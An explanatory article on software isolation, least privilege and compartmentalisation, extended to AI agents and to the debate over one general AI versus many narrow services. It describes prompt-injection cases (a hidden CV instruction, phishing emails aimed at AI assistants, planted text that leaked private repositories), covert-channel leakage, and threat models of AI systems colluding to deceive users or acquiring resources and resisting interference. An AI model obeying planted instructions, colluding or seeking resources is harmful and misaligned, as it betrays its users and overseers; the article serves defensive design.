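# Concentrated or Compartmentalised Capability in Software: Effects on Harm and Benefit

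## What it means to isolate a powerful program

Software isolation is the practice of running a program, or part of one, so that it can reach only some of the data, devices and other programs around it. Operating systems, web browsers and mail servers rely on it, and developers now apply it to artificial intelligence systems that act on a user's behalf. Isolation is meant to limit damage, since large programs contain mistakes, attackers find some of them, and a failing program can damage anything it can reach. But broad access is often also what makes a program useful. For example, a calendar that cannot read a user's mail cannot enter a meeting that a colleague proposed by mail. An integration benefit is value that exists only because parts can share data, authority or abilities.

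The engineering problem goes back to the time-sharing computers of the 1960s, which several people used at once. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) gave the field much of its vocabulary. Some early systems kept their users completely separate, and Saltzer and Schroeder remarked that, as far as protection and sharing went, each user might as well have had a private machine. More commonly, the isolation was partial, and everyone could read a public library.

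### Capability and authority

Capability is what a system is able to do. Authority is what it may read, change or set in motion, whatever its abilities. A chess program that runs with an administrator's rights has little capability and a great deal of authority; a strong AI model that can only print answers on a screen is the opposite case. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives the example of a research agent that could compose a valid order to a stockbroker but has no permission to place one. Its assigned role does not alter that permission, and instructions about the role may steer the agent's behaviour without amounting to an enforceable limit. (Security engineers also use "capability" for an unforgeable ticket that opens access to some object, which is a matter of authority.)

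*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa, 2026) defines an agent's effective authority at a given moment as the set of operation-resource pairs that it can cause the surrounding system to carry out, either directly or through a credential or tool within its reach. One such pair is "write" and "this mailbox". Under this definition, if a program cannot open a file itself but can get a helper to open it, its effective authority includes opening that file.

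An attacker who takes over an ordinary program brings their own skills, so the program's authority limits the damage more than its intended purpose does. With an AI model, capability also matters, because the model itself works out how to use its access.

### Compartments, channels and least privilege

A monolith is a program whose parts all share the same authority, so a flaw in the image-decoding code also exposes the code that holds passwords. A compartment is a part with its own limited authority, behind an enforced boundary. Saltzer and Schroeder pictured a wall around each thing worth protecting, with a door and a guard who checks every request. The door is a channel, which is any permitted route for data or requests to cross the boundary. In their usage, complete isolation leaves no channel.

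*SoK: Software Compartmentalization* (Lefeuvre, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2024), a review of 211 research efforts and 61 mainstream systems, counts a program as compartmentalised only if a policy divides it into two or more domains with different permissions and that policy is enforced while the program runs. A program whose source code is divided into modules is still a monolith if every module runs with the same rights.

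Compartments also fail through their channels. If the picture decoder cannot read the password file, but a file service on the other side of the boundary will fetch any file the decoder names, then isolating the decoder does not protect the password file. Engineers call the file service a confused deputy, meaning a privileged component that a less privileged party manipulates into acting for it. Preventing this requires checking all data and requests that cross the boundary. Even then, some information may leak. Saltzer and Schroeder noted that a confined program can signal to the outside by varying how often it moves memory to and from the disk, or by stopping, so that its puzzled user asks the program's author for help. They thought complete confinement on a shared machine very difficult and perhaps impossible.

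Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least privilege offers a standard for how much authority a compartment should have. Under this principle, every program and every user should work with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". This limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of interactions among privileged programs, which makes misuse less likely and leaves fewer programs to audit when someone suspects misuse. Saltzer and Schroeder presented this and seven other principles as warnings rather than absolute rules, so a design that violates one deserves careful review.

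The principle is hard to apply because a program needs enough authority to do its job while the data stays protected. Lefeuvre and colleagues observe that developers who draw boundaries by hand give some compartments too little authority to work reliably and others more than is safe. Saltzer and Schroeder describe a company that buys a sorting program from an outside supplier. The program is useless unless it can read the company's data, but without a full audit nobody can be sure that it does not copy the data elsewhere. For most organisations, banning outside programs would cost far too much. The alternative is to let the program read the data but deny it any means of passing the data on.

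### Whom the boundary protects

Lefeuvre and colleagues sort compartments into three kinds, according to which side distrusts the other. A sandbox takes authority away from an untrusted part to protect everything else. It is often used for the code in a web server that interprets requests from strangers. A safebox takes authority away from the rest of the system to protect one trusted part, such as the code that holds cryptographic keys. Under mutual distrust, neither side has authority over the other. Saltzer and Schroeder described this arrangement for borrowed software, where the borrower runs the program outside their own domain and the lender wraps it so that the borrower cannot tamper with its insides.

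How a program is isolated determines how much damage a break-in can do. An attacker who takes over a sandboxed request handler gains access to very little. If only the keys are isolated, in a safebox, the same attacker can damage everything except the keys, and may still be able to use the safebox to sign something.

### Four practices that share a name

People use "isolation" for at least four things. One is limiting what a whole program can access, for instance by running it with no network connection and letting it use only one folder. The program keeps all its abilities but has less authority to use them.

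Privilege separation splits one program into parts with different privileges. A typical server built this way runs as two processes. The larger one handles untrusted input and has almost no privileges, while a small one keeps the privileges and answers a short list of requests. Lefeuvre and colleagues use "compartmentalization" only for divisions inside one program and exclude the sandboxing of whole applications from their study.

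A third practice is to divide abilities among several narrower programs, so that one translates, another writes code and another plans journeys. This makes each program less capable but does not necessarily reduce its authority, and a narrow program with an administrator's password is still dangerous. If the programs exchange messages freely, the group may also recover the abilities that each member lacks.

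The remaining practice limits who may use a program, or what it connects to. In Saltzer and Schroeder's airline example, a boarding agent may print the passenger list for a flight but a reservation agent may not. Similarly, a company may offer an AI model only to approved customers. The program is unchanged for people with access, while everyone else loses its benefits entirely.

Evidence about one of these practices does not easily apply to the others. The fact that privilege separation contained a break-in on a mail server is no reason to think that ten narrow AI models are safer than one general model.

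### Agents and planted instructions

An AI agent is a model that acts through tools, for example by running code, browsing the web or sending messages. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (Frontier Model Forum, 2026) acknowledges that the term has no settled definition, but gives a similar working description of an agent as a system that uses external tools to perform goal-directed tasks for a user.

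Agents are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in material that the agent reads and the agent obeys it as an instruction. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C (2025), a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a job applicant who hides a line in a CV telling the screening system to approve them. A language model predicts the next fragment of text from all the text before it, and nothing in that process separates commands from data. Databases suffered from a similar attack, SQL injection, until engineers found a cure in queries that prevent a visitor's input from running as a command. David C thinks it quite possible that language models will never have such a cure, and calls them inherently confusable deputies. He therefore advises constraining the system's actions with conventional software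 and reducing an agent's privileges to those of whoever wrote the text it is processing.

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, points out that these models are vulnerable for the same reason people value them, which is that they follow instructions in ordinary language. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Infosecurity Magazine, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda has found the attack outside laboratories, in phishing emails that carry hidden instructions for the recipient's AI assistant. Barracuda did not say how widespread the campaign was.

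Least privilege therefore recurs in nearly every discussion of agents. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes it the first principle for agents and calls for an agent's permissions to change with its current task. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) argues that the principle is both more important for agents and harder to achieve, because their value lies in flexible execution and developers are tempted to give them many tools and credentials at the start.

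An agent also has more boundaries than a conventional program. Jing, Hu and colleagues distinguish five in their July 2026 survey, *Isolation as a First-Class Principle for LLM-Agent System Safety*.

| Boundary between the agent and | What should hold | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| its user | The user's text remains a request or data, below the developer's instructions | The text overrides those instructions |
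| its tools | Tools extend what the agent can do without steering its decisions | The agent takes a tool's output or description for a command |
| execution | A check can delay or block a decision before it has effects | Model output runs at once, including unsafe code |
| other agents | A message from another agent is a bounded contribution | One hijacked agent passes its instructions on to the rest |
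| the environment | Web pages, documents and emails remain observations | The agent acts on outside text as though it had authority |

Jing and colleagues give each boundary a contract that sets how much trust, authority, capability and stored state may pass, and they count a transfer as a violation only if it exceeds the contract. They classify a failure by the first boundary it violates. For example, a poisoned web page first breaches the environment boundary, and may then distort the agent's choice of tools and lead to a harmful action. A defence that holds at one boundary therefore does not secure the whole system, although a check just before execution can still stop an attack that has passed the earlier boundaries.

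### An assistant that reads mail

Suppose an assistant has permission to read incoming mail, open the user's private files and send messages, much like the "Email-Bot" in Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025). A stranger emails the user and hides in the message an instruction to collect confidential files and forward them. The assistant reads the email, opens the files and sends them, each time using a permission that the user granted for good reason.

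If the assistant loses access to email, a stranger can no longer reach it by planting text in a message. It also can no longer summarise the inbox or notice urgent requests, which may be most of what the user wanted from it. It can still send a file to the wrong person by mistake, and a document from outside may also contain planted text.

If the assistant keeps access to the user's email but loses access to their private files, an attacker who hijacks it can no longer steal those files. The assistant also can't write replies that depend on them, such as sending a client the agreed price or attaching the current contract. A hijacked assistant can still send phishing messages to the user's friends and leak secrets from the mailbox itself. Willison imagines an attacker asking for the password-reset emails.

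If the assistant has no permission to send email, nothing it reads can make it send any. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) makes the same point about hijacking. The user loses automatic replies but can still have the assistant write drafts, then check and send each one. A hidden instruction can still make the assistant describe a fraudulent email as urgent, which can lead the user to do the damage. Data can also leak in ways people may not think of as sending, because a request for a web image or a link the user clicks can carry stolen text in its address.

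Permissions can be narrowed as well as removed. The Frontier Model Forum suggests accepting mail only from trusted senders, or letting the assistant write only to approved recipients, but warns that such limits may make an agent less usable. For example, the assistant could not write to a new customer who had not yet been approved. In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) instead restrict the assistant to a plan it makes in advance. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to their boss, it commits to reading the calendar and then writing to that one address. Text planted in the calendar can corrupt the body of the message but cannot add a step or change the recipient. The assistant also cannot act on a legitimate request that it discovers only while reading, and Beurer-Kellner and colleagues acknowledge that their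 designs stop agents from solving arbitrary tasks.

The right limit can change from one hour to the next. Parkinson and colleagues describe a coding assistant connected to GitHub, a site where programmers store their projects. A common type of access token gives it about 40 tools, 16 of which can make changes, on every project the user can reach. Summarising the open issues of one project takes two read-only tools. An attacker reportedly exploited such broad access by planting text in a public project, which led an agent to publish its user's private projects. A token that could only read the one project would have prevented the theft, but it would also have blocked the user's next task, repairing a failing build.

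Experiments on agents usually measure harm by the attack success rate, which is the share of attacked tasks in which the attacker achieves their goal, and benefit by the task completion rate, which is the share of ordinary tasks that the system finishes correctly. These rates don't measure how many unanswered letters would be as bad as one stolen contract, and a boundary that lowers the completion rate on one set of tasks may not lower it on another. The evidence has to show when a boundary removes more harm than benefit.

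## Security theory: when a boundary blocks more harm than benefit

A small model compares the losses that boundaries prevent with the useful exchanges they block. Its numbers are illustrative, not measured.

### A model of loss

Suppose attackers break into a monolith with probability p in a given year, and everything the program can reach is worth V. A break-in exposes all of it, so the average yearly loss is pV. If p is 0.1 and V is 100, the average yearly loss is 10.

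Now split the program into k compartments that each hold an equal share of the assets, V/k. Attackers still break in somewhere with probability p, but they land in one compartment. From there the compromise spreads to each of the other k − 1 compartments with probability q. The attackers end up with 1 + q(k − 1) compartments on average, so the average yearly loss is:

(pV/k)(1 + q(k − 1))

With five compartments, the loss is 2 if nothing spreads (q = 0) and 4 if q is 0.25. If q is 1, the loss is 10 again, so the boundaries make no difference. Each added compartment helps less than the one before. With q at 0.25, going from five compartments to ten lowers the loss from 4 to 3.25, and no number of compartments brings it below 2.5. Beyond a certain point, it is better to strengthen the existing boundaries than to add new ones.

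The formula assumes that splitting the program leaves the total chance of a break-in unchanged. If instead each of the five compartments is as easy to break into as the monolith, and break-ins are independent, the average loss is 10 even when q is 0. The chance of losing something in a given year rises from 10% to 41%, while the chance of losing everything falls from 10% to 1 in 100,000. An owner who could survive small losses but not a total one would still prefer the compartments.

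Compartments may also share a fault, for example in the operating system beneath them. If a fifth of break-ins exploit such a fault and open all five compartments at once, the average loss with otherwise perfect boundaries is 3.6 instead of 2. Miller calls this platform risk in *Robust Composition* (2006), because the platform is a central point of failure for every program that runs on it. Lefeuvre and colleagues note that compartments typically depend on the processor and the software that enforces the boundaries, and sometimes also on the compiler and the operating system's core.

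Dividing the assets unequally doesn't change the average loss if attackers are equally likely to break into any compartment, but some compartments are usually more exposed than others. Suppose one compartment holds 80 of the 100 and the other four hold 5 each, with q at 0. The average yearly loss is 0.5 if every break-in lands in a small compartment and 8 if every break-in lands in the large one. The boundaries therefore do little good if the compartment that handles strangers' input also holds most of the assets.

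### A model of benefit

Suppose the program has ten functions, such as mail, calendar and contacts, and its integration benefit comes from pairs of functions that work together. Ten functions form 45 pairs, which we can assume are equally valuable. Dividing the functions into five compartments of two keeps 5 pairs within compartments and splits the other 40 across boundaries. The program keeps 11% of the benefit if none of the split pairs can work together, and 91% if nine-tenths of them can.

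| Arrangement | Average yearly loss | Integration benefit kept |
|---|---|---|
| Monolith | 10 | 100% |
| Five compartments with channels (q = 0.25, nine-tenths of crossings work) | 4 | 91% |
| Five sealed compartments (q = 0, no crossings) | 2 | 11% |

Let B be the yearly value of all 45 pairs, in the same units as the losses. Compared with the monolith, compartments with channels reduce losses by 6 but give up about 9% of B, so they are the better choice if B is below 67.5. Sealing the compartments reduces losses by another 2 but gives up a further 80% of B, so it is worthwhile only if B is below 2.5. In this example, complete isolation makes sense only for functions that gain almost nothing from each other.

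Treating all pairs as equal probably understates the value of sealed compartments, since designers can group the functions that need each other most. If the five pairs inside the compartments accounted for half the total value, sealing would preserve that half. Miller, following the economist Herbert Simon, observes that the parts of complex systems communicate much more within a subsystem than between subsystems. The model also ignores what each function is worth alone, and some functions, such as a calculator, need no connections.

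The spread of attacks and the success of crossings are separate quantities in the table, but they are linked, because a channel that carries more requests usually gives an attacker more opportunities. Much of the theory of secure design is about weakening that link.

### Miller's case for fine-grained authority

Miller uses the card game Solitaire as an example. On an ordinary computer, the game runs with all of its user's authority, so a corrupted copy could delete any of the user's files or search their email for secrets to sell. Running it as an isolated applet prevents this, but also stops it from saving a score to a file. A sandbox with a fixed list of permissions is a compromise, but often nobody knows in advance which permissions a program will need, and its needs change as it runs. Miller proposes granting a program only the authority it needs, at the moment it needs it.

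How much authority a task needs depends on how the program learns what to work on. Miller compares two Unix commands that can both copy a file. The command "cp" receives the names of two files and looks them up itself, so it must have permission to open any file the user might name. When "cat" does the same job, the user's command shell opens the two files and hands them over, so "cat" needs permission to read one file and write to the other. (Unix in fact gives both programs all of the user's authority.)

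Miller and his collaborators applied this idea in CapDesk, an experimental desktop, and Polaris, a tool for Windows. Polaris runs a program such as Excel in a separate account with very little authority. When the user double-clicks a spreadsheet, that action also gives the account permission to edit that one file. The user has to choose the file anyway, so granting permission requires no extra effort. According to Miller, Polaris users regularly left macros on because they no longer feared their own documents. In the model's terms, nearly all crossings work while q stays low.

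On this view, fine-grained authority lets programs that distrust each other cooperate more closely while being less vulnerable. Miller and Shapiro therefore argue in *Paradigm Regained* for judging access control partly by how well it distributes the rights needed for cooperation while limiting the spread of rights that create vulnerabilities.

Miller also argues that the gains multiply when designers limit authority at several levels: among the people in an organisation, the applications each person runs, the modules of an application and the objects within a module. For example, if each of the four levels removed half of the remaining exposure, one-sixteenth would be left. Miller gives no such figure and acknowledges that he does not know how to quantify the effect. He pictures risk as a grid with a row for each program and a column for each asset. A row's height is the chance that an attacker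 corrupts the program, a column's width is the damage from abusing the asset, and a cell is filled if the program has authority over the asset. The total filled area measures the risk. He doesn't draw the grid to scale because the necessary knowledge is largely unavailable, as are the values of p, q and V for most real systems.

*Robust Composition* offers a design argument and working prototypes as evidence. One prototype, a browser, was only a proof of concept, and reviewers found many vulnerabilities in it. Miller also acknowledges that CapDesk holds all of its user's authority, so a flaw in it exposes everything, and that Polaris can restrict Excel as a whole but can't divide authority among its parts. The worst case he found among everyday programs was the email client, because even the least authority it needs is a dangerous combination.

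### Bernstein's objection

Daniel Bernstein wrote the mail server qmail in the 1990s because he was sick of the security holes in Sendmail, then the most popular mail server. In 1997 he offered $500 to the first person to publish a security hole in qmail. Ten years later nobody had found one, and more than a million servers were running qmail. It consists of separate programs under separate accounts, so its record might look like a success for least privilege.

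Bernstein (2007), in *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0*, disagrees. He attributes qmail's security record to few bugs (he knew of four in the 1.0 releases) and little code (about half as much as Sendmail had in 1998). He writes that minimising privilege did not help qmail at all and calls the principle of least privilege "fundamentally wrong". He argues that it may reduce the damage from some security holes but almost never fixes them, and so distracts programmers from work of lasting value.

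Bernstein's main example is the Netscape browser's "DNS helper", which looked up the network addresses of websites. Researchers had confined it so that it could not read the user's disk, but an attacker could still use a bug to take over the helper, falsify the addresses it returned and steal the user's web connections. Bernstein argues that the confinement therefore did not remove the need to fix bugs in the helper. He applies the same reasoning to his own program, qmail. An attacker who took over the part that sends mail could not have taken over the machine, but could have stolen and corrupted all outgoing mail. This is the case of unequal assets, in which attackers take over the part that holds the valuable assets.

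Bernstein still supports some boundaries. He recommends fewer bugs, less code and less trusted code. He calls code untrusted if nothing it does can violate the user's security requirements. For example, a program that converts JPEG pictures to bitmaps can run in a sandbox where it can only read one picture, write one bitmap and use a limited amount of memory. An attacker who takes control of the converter can choose the bitmap, but could have done that anyway by sending a different picture. The sandbox doesn't make the converter less useful, because the converter needs no other access. Following Bernstein's suggestions, Ariel Berkman rebuilt almost all of a standard Unix picture viewer as a series of filters sandboxed in this way.

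This method is harder to apply when a program combines data from several sources. A mail program's list of subjects draws on many messages, and a bug could let one message change another's entry. Bernstein suggests merging the sources as late as possible, so that less code handles the combined data. But the benefit of integration often comes from the merging itself. The mail assistant that checks a message against a calendar and a contract must combine all three to write a useful reply. Bernstein admits that he put none of qmail's own code into such sandboxes.

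Later writers have accepted part of Bernstein's argument. *Some thoughts on security after ten years of qmail 1.0* (2018), a review with the same title as his paper, agrees with the paper overall but doubts its claim that least privilege brings no progress towards a secure system. *Qmail retrospective* (2025) accepts that the bug still needs fixing, but points out that crashing an online shop is not the same as stealing its customers' names, addresses and credit cards. Lefeuvre and colleagues call least privilege the last line of defence when other protections fail or a flaw is still unknown. They also name qmail among the early examples that later compartmentalised programs followed.

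The DNS helper example supports both sides of the argument. Course slides from the University of Minnesota use it to illustrate ineffective privilege separation. By their account, a bug exposed the user's private files before the helper was confined and their private web data afterwards, so the confinement did protect the files. Bernstein is right that it didn't change the chance of a break-in or protect the data the helper already handled. But average loss depends on the damage as well as the chance, so his claim that limiting damage brings no progress is too strong. His claim about distraction is harder to assess, because it depends on what programmers would otherwise have done with their time, and none of these replies measures that.

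### The confused deputy

An attack can cross a correctly enforced boundary. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from the 1970s about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Its compiler, a program that translates source code into a form the machine can run, kept statistics in a file in the system directory, so the staff gave it permission to write to any file there. Users could also name a file to receive debugging output. One user named the company's billing file, which was in the same directory. The user had no permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, and the billing information was lost.

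Hardy shows why the obvious fixes fail. The compiler can't refuse to write to other directories, because users have good reasons to send output there. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't protect the other sensitive files in that directory, or any added later. The code that wrote the output had been correct until someone gave the compiler its extra permission.

In Hardy's analysis, the compiler had authority from two sources, its user and its own licence, but no way to specify which to use. Tymshare added a command for switching between the two, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy's preferred solution is the unforgeable ticket that identifies a file and permits its use. The user hands over a ticket for the output file, and the compiler holds its own ticket for the statistics file. A user with no ticket for the billing file can't direct the compiler to it.

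Tickets alone do not stop every confused deputy attack, as Rajani, Garg and Rezk proved in *On access control, capabilities, their equivalence, and confused deputy attacks*. The paper gives what they believe to be the first formal definition of a program free of such attacks. Tickets prevent many attacks in which the attacker specifies the target explicitly, but an attacker can also specify it implicitly, for instance by supplying a number that leads the deputy to pick one of its own files. Rajani and colleagues found restrictions under which tickets prevent all confused deputy attacks, but these would make a programming language useless for almost all practical purposes. They also proved that a system can prevent the attacks with fewer restrictions by tracking where each value came from. This approach is related to the information-flow labels that some AI agents now use.

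The person or program that checks a channel therefore has to know what a request is for. Lefeuvre and colleagues find that automatic tools for dividing programs save developers effort but capture less of a program's meaning, so they are worse at preventing confused deputies. How often real interfaces contain such flaws has to be measured. Judging what a request is for is even harder for a language model, which does not separate commands from data.

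### The confinement problem

A program can also leak data it needs to do its job, such as the company data that Saltzer and Schroeder's sorting program reads. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, asks how a customer can stop a program from passing such data to the program's owner. A leak generally leaves no sign, unlike wrong answers, which give the customer evidence for a complaint.

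Lampson lists ways for data to escape. The program can store the data until its owner next calls it, write it to a file that the owner can read, or send a message. It can also encode a few bits in the bill for its services. A subtler method works even if the program can only read files, as long as the system prevents anyone from writing to a file while another program has it open. The program signals a 1 by opening a file and a 0 by leaving it closed, and the owner's program detects the difference by trying to open the same file for writing. The two programs use two more files to signal when each is ready for the next bit.

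Lampson sorts these routes into storage, legitimate channels such as the bill, and covert channels, which are not intended for communication, such as the program's effect on the machine's speed. Forbidding the program to call any other program would prevent leaks, but Lampson considers this quite impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system count as calls. His alternative lets a confined program call others if each is trusted or also confined. The customer must also control everything the program puts into legitimate and covert channels. For example, the customer works out the bill from published prices, and the operating system may slow the program down or add pointless disk activity so that its speed reveals nothing.

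This can take a lot of resources, so Lampson suggests a less demanding option for customers who can tolerate some leakage: limiting how fast the covert channels can carry data. Whether this is enough depends on the size of the data. At one bit per second, a 256-bit encryption key would leak in just over four minutes, while a gigabyte of video would take about 250 years.

Miller solves the confinement problem only for open channels and does not claim to stop covert signals. In his design, the customer receives a program as bare code and supplies every connection it will have, so the program can reach only what the customer gives it. The buyer of an old pocket calculator had a similar assurance, because they could see that no wires came out of it. Miller's method requires a platform that both customer and supplier trust. Lampson warns that some programs will stop working when confined, so even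 successful confinement removes some benefit.

### What someone can assemble from several parts

Restricting each part of a system does not necessarily restrict what someone can do by combining the parts. Suppose one program can read a company's customer records but can't send anything outside, and another can send messages outside but can't read the records. Together they can leak the records if the first can pass text to the second. Similarly, in Hardy's incident, the user could name the billing file but not write to it, and the compiler could write to it but would not have done so if the user hadn't named it.

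Some limits on individual parts also limit the group. If ten programs may each spend at most $100, together they can spend at most $1,000. But if ten services may each reveal a different tenth of a customer list, someone who uses all ten gets the whole list. Other harms require a sequence of steps, so a combination of parts can do something that no single part could do even partially. Checking ten parts separately takes ten checks, but they form 1,013 different groups of two or more. In the benefit model, 40 of the 45 useful pairs crossed a boundary, and an attacker could also use each of those crossings to combine two parts.

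The alternative is to limit the connections. Lampson's rule does this by extending confinement to every untrusted program that a confined program calls. In Miller's system, a program can receive access to something only from a program that already has that access and can already reach the recipient, so an analyst can trace how far access might spread. This works only if all the programs run on platforms that enforce the rule. Miller notes that any channel that carries data between machines on an open network can also carry secret keys, and a machine that learns another's keys can act with the authority of both.

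People can also combine programs that have no connection to each other. Someone can ask one service for half of an answer, ask another for the rest, and put the halves together. No boundary between the services prevents this, because the person carries the data across. People can combine the abilities of separate programs in the same way, and researchers have tested this by combining AI models.

### Judging a defence by what an injection adds

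To compare defences, a designer needs to define which disclosures count as harm. The traditional standard, noninterference, requires that nothing an outsider sees depends on the secret data. Dongol (2026), in *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection*, argues that this is too strict for useful agents. A calendar assistant, for example, must reveal when its user is free to answer meeting requests. Designers can list permitted disclosures instead, but they need a new list for each task. Counting every injection the agent obeys as a breach is also too strict, because a stranger who plants the instruction "send your calendar" learns only what a genuine meeting request would have revealed.

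Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary reference agent that follows the same plan under the same monitor (a conventional program that allows or denies each action) but never obeys untrusted text. If the attacker does the same things in two runs with different user secrets and sees different results, the agent has leaked the difference between those secrets. An agent is relatively secure if the reference agent, given some input from the attacker, could also leak every difference that the real one leaks. The calendar assistant passes this test. If it also holds a password-reset code and an injection makes it send the code, it fails, because no email would make the reference agent do that. An earlier verdict can therefore stop being valid when the assistant is given more data.

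Dongol gave a machine-checked proof that one kind of boundary meets this standard whatever the agent's plan. By the time the agent first reads untrusted text, the monitor must have withdrawn every tool that an injection could use, and it must never give those tools back. If the agent reads an email and then a secret, and only afterwards loses the ability to send, an instruction injected through the email can make the agent send the secret first.

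Asking the user for approval is less reliable. If the user approves sending a message without specifying its contents, an injection can use that approval to send private data instead, and the real reply never goes out. If the user approves the exact text, an injected message gets through only when the private data matches that text. An attacker who sees only the contents and order of messages then learns nothing extra. But in the matching case the reply leaves one step early, so an attacker who can measure when it leaves learns that the data matches, a leak similar to Lampson's covert channels.

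The proof about withdrawing tools assumes that each injection triggers a single action and that the model obeys on a schedule fixed in advance. The approach applies only to agents that commit to a plan before they read untrusted text, because an agent that chooses each action as it goes has no plan for a reference agent to follow. It also covers only leaks, so it doesn't address an injection that deletes files without revealing anything.

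The definition also permits some serious leaks. Suppose an agent's normal task is to tell a stranger whether a guess at a four-digit code is right. An injection that makes the agent reveal the whole code still satisfies the definition, because the stranger could already distinguish any two codes by guessing one of them. Dongol gives a stricter version for cases where the amount revealed in one exchange matters.

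Relative security also does not measure lost benefit. If a monitor removes an agent's sending tool after the agent reads an email, the agent can't reply. The reference agent runs under the same monitor and can't reply either, so comparing the two does not reveal the loss. Even a monitor that denies every action satisfies relative security, so Dongol requires a separate check that the agent can still complete its tasks.

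## Arguments about one general AI system or many narrow ones

The boundaries described so far limit a program's authority but not its abilities. Another approach divides the abilities, so that no single AI system can do everything. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) argues for this approach at book length. Earlier writing on advanced AI had often assumed a single agent with artificial general intelligence (AGI) that rewrites itself, becomes far more capable than people and pursues its own goals. Drexler argues that people could use the same abilities without building such an agent.

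### AI as a collection of services

Drexler uses "service" to mean a task that a system performs for a person or another program. He expects advanced AI to consist of many services that call on one another, and he names this arrangement "comprehensive AI services".

A typical service delivers a limited result with limited resources in a limited time. For example, a translation system turns one text into another and then stops. It may need deep knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology to translate well, but its task is still only to translate.

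These limits are meant to answer the instrumental convergence argument, which holds that agents with very different goals would all benefit from staying in operation and acquiring resources. Drexler recalls the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky remarking, around 1990, that even an agent whose goal was to play the best possible chess could benefit from converting every accessible resource into chess-playing machinery. If the task is to translate one sentence, such schemes only waste effort, and training that penalises waste will tend to remove them. Drexler compares this to the way designing a car for racing makes it useless as a bus. Whether the comparison holds depends on what developers choose to penalise, because a deadline alone does not limit what a system may do before then.

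A set of specialised services might match a general agent. No single task needs every ability, so the general agent's advantage would be that it can learn new skills. Drexler treats developing new skills as a service too. When a client needs something new, some services interpret the request and suggest designs, others build and test the system, and others monitor it in use and upgrade it. Each of these tasks is finite, and if the services can together develop any further service, they can cover everything a general agent could do. But that is nearly true by definition, and it leaves open whether they would do the work as cheaply or as well.

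Drexler's argument about efficiency is that learning and doing are separate in software. A company can collect experience from all its self-driving cars, train new software centrally, test it and send it to every car. A fleet of N cars gathers a given amount of experience in 1/N of the time one car would take, so 1,000 cars can gather a year of continuous driving in just under nine hours. The cars don't have to learn anything, and the software on the road can be exactly the version that passed the tests.

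### Controls between services

Dividing the work among components gives developers more places to intervene. Modern AI models are hard to interpret, but Drexler points out that developers can still decide what information each component receives, how much computing power it may use and whether it keeps memory between tasks. A component cannot pass on information it never had, even if its messages are hard to interpret. Developers can also test components separately and reuse the reliable ones.

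Limiting a system's information doesn't suit every service. Drexler acknowledges that a good translation system needs knowledge of almost everything, so its safety has to come from training it for one task. This gives weaker assurance than limiting its information, since a system with broad knowledge may be able to do more than its developers trained it to do.

Services can also check each other. A developer might ask several systems for a design and have several others criticise the proposals. Some writers object that very capable systems would collude to deceive their users. Drexler replies that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is much harder among many different systems that have no memory of earlier rounds and don't know who else is involved, especially if a single dissenting critic can expose the deception. He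 adds that varied proposers and critics give better answers, so developers have good reason to use them anyway.

Commercial incentives, however, may favour running many copies of one model. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) lists this as an advantage of AI agents, because copies are easier to coordinate. But similarity is also one of Drexler's conditions for collusion, so a company that saves money by running its proposers and critics on the same model loses some protection against it.

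### When services add up to an agent

Drexler concedes that there is "no bright line between safe CAI [comprehensive AI] services and unsafe AGI agents". Services that can build any system can build a dangerous agent, and he expects someone to do so unless others prevent it. Linked services might also start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it.

He denies that separate AI services must form a single agent. A client can consult one service and then its competitor, which would be impossible if the two were one agent, and services with opposing aims need not share an overall goal. Still, he notes that the world economy already acquires resources and improves its technology, although nobody directs it as a whole. A large set of services could have similar tendencies, and he calls for research on when these become dangerous.

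Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind build on Drexler's model but draw a more worrying conclusion. They suggest that general intelligence might first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which has it alone. In their small-scale example, four agents produce a financial analysis that none could produce alone. One coordinates the work, another searches for news and company filings, a third extracts the figures, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. On a larger scale, a better coordinating program might suddenly make an existing network far more capable. Tests of individual agents would miss this, so Tomašev and colleagues propose monitoring which tasks groups can complete that no single member can.

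The patchwork is a hypothesis about the future, and experiments are needed to measure how much better groups of agents perform than single ones. But if the hypothesis is right, narrow agents could pool their abilities, much as the ten services described earlier could together reveal a whole customer list.

The word "service" is also vague. Robin Hanson, in *How Lumpy AI Services?*, quotes a critic who thinks the term makes sense for present software but may not for much more powerful AI. An image classifier provides a service, and so does a system that plans a company's strategy. "Raise our share price over the next ten years" is a task for a client, but acquiring resources and resisting interference would help a system do it. To judge whether a service is bounded, one therefore has to know how long it runs, what it remembers, what resources it can obtain and what authority it has.

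### Tools, agents and competition

An older proposal would deny AI systems any authority to act. In 2011 Holden Karnofsky suggested that advanced AI could work like Google Maps, which calculates a good route and displays it but leaves the driving to the user. An agent works out the best action and carries it out, whereas a "tool" in this sense only reports it.

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, Gwern argues that tools will lose to agents in two ways. The first is economic. People want a result, such as reaching a destination, and a tool gives them only a means to it, such as directions. Human approval also takes time. If a person accounts for half the time each stock trade takes, even an infinitely fast program can only double the speed of trading. In general, if the person's share of the time is h, the maximum speed-up is 1/h. As programs get faster, the person's share rises, so the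 gain from removing the person grows.

A person working with a program may also stop adding anything useful. In "advanced chess", players compete with the help of chess programs. At first the humans chose most of the moves. By around 2007, according to Gwern, teams increasingly won because the opposing human had made a mistake, sometimes by clicking on the wrong square.

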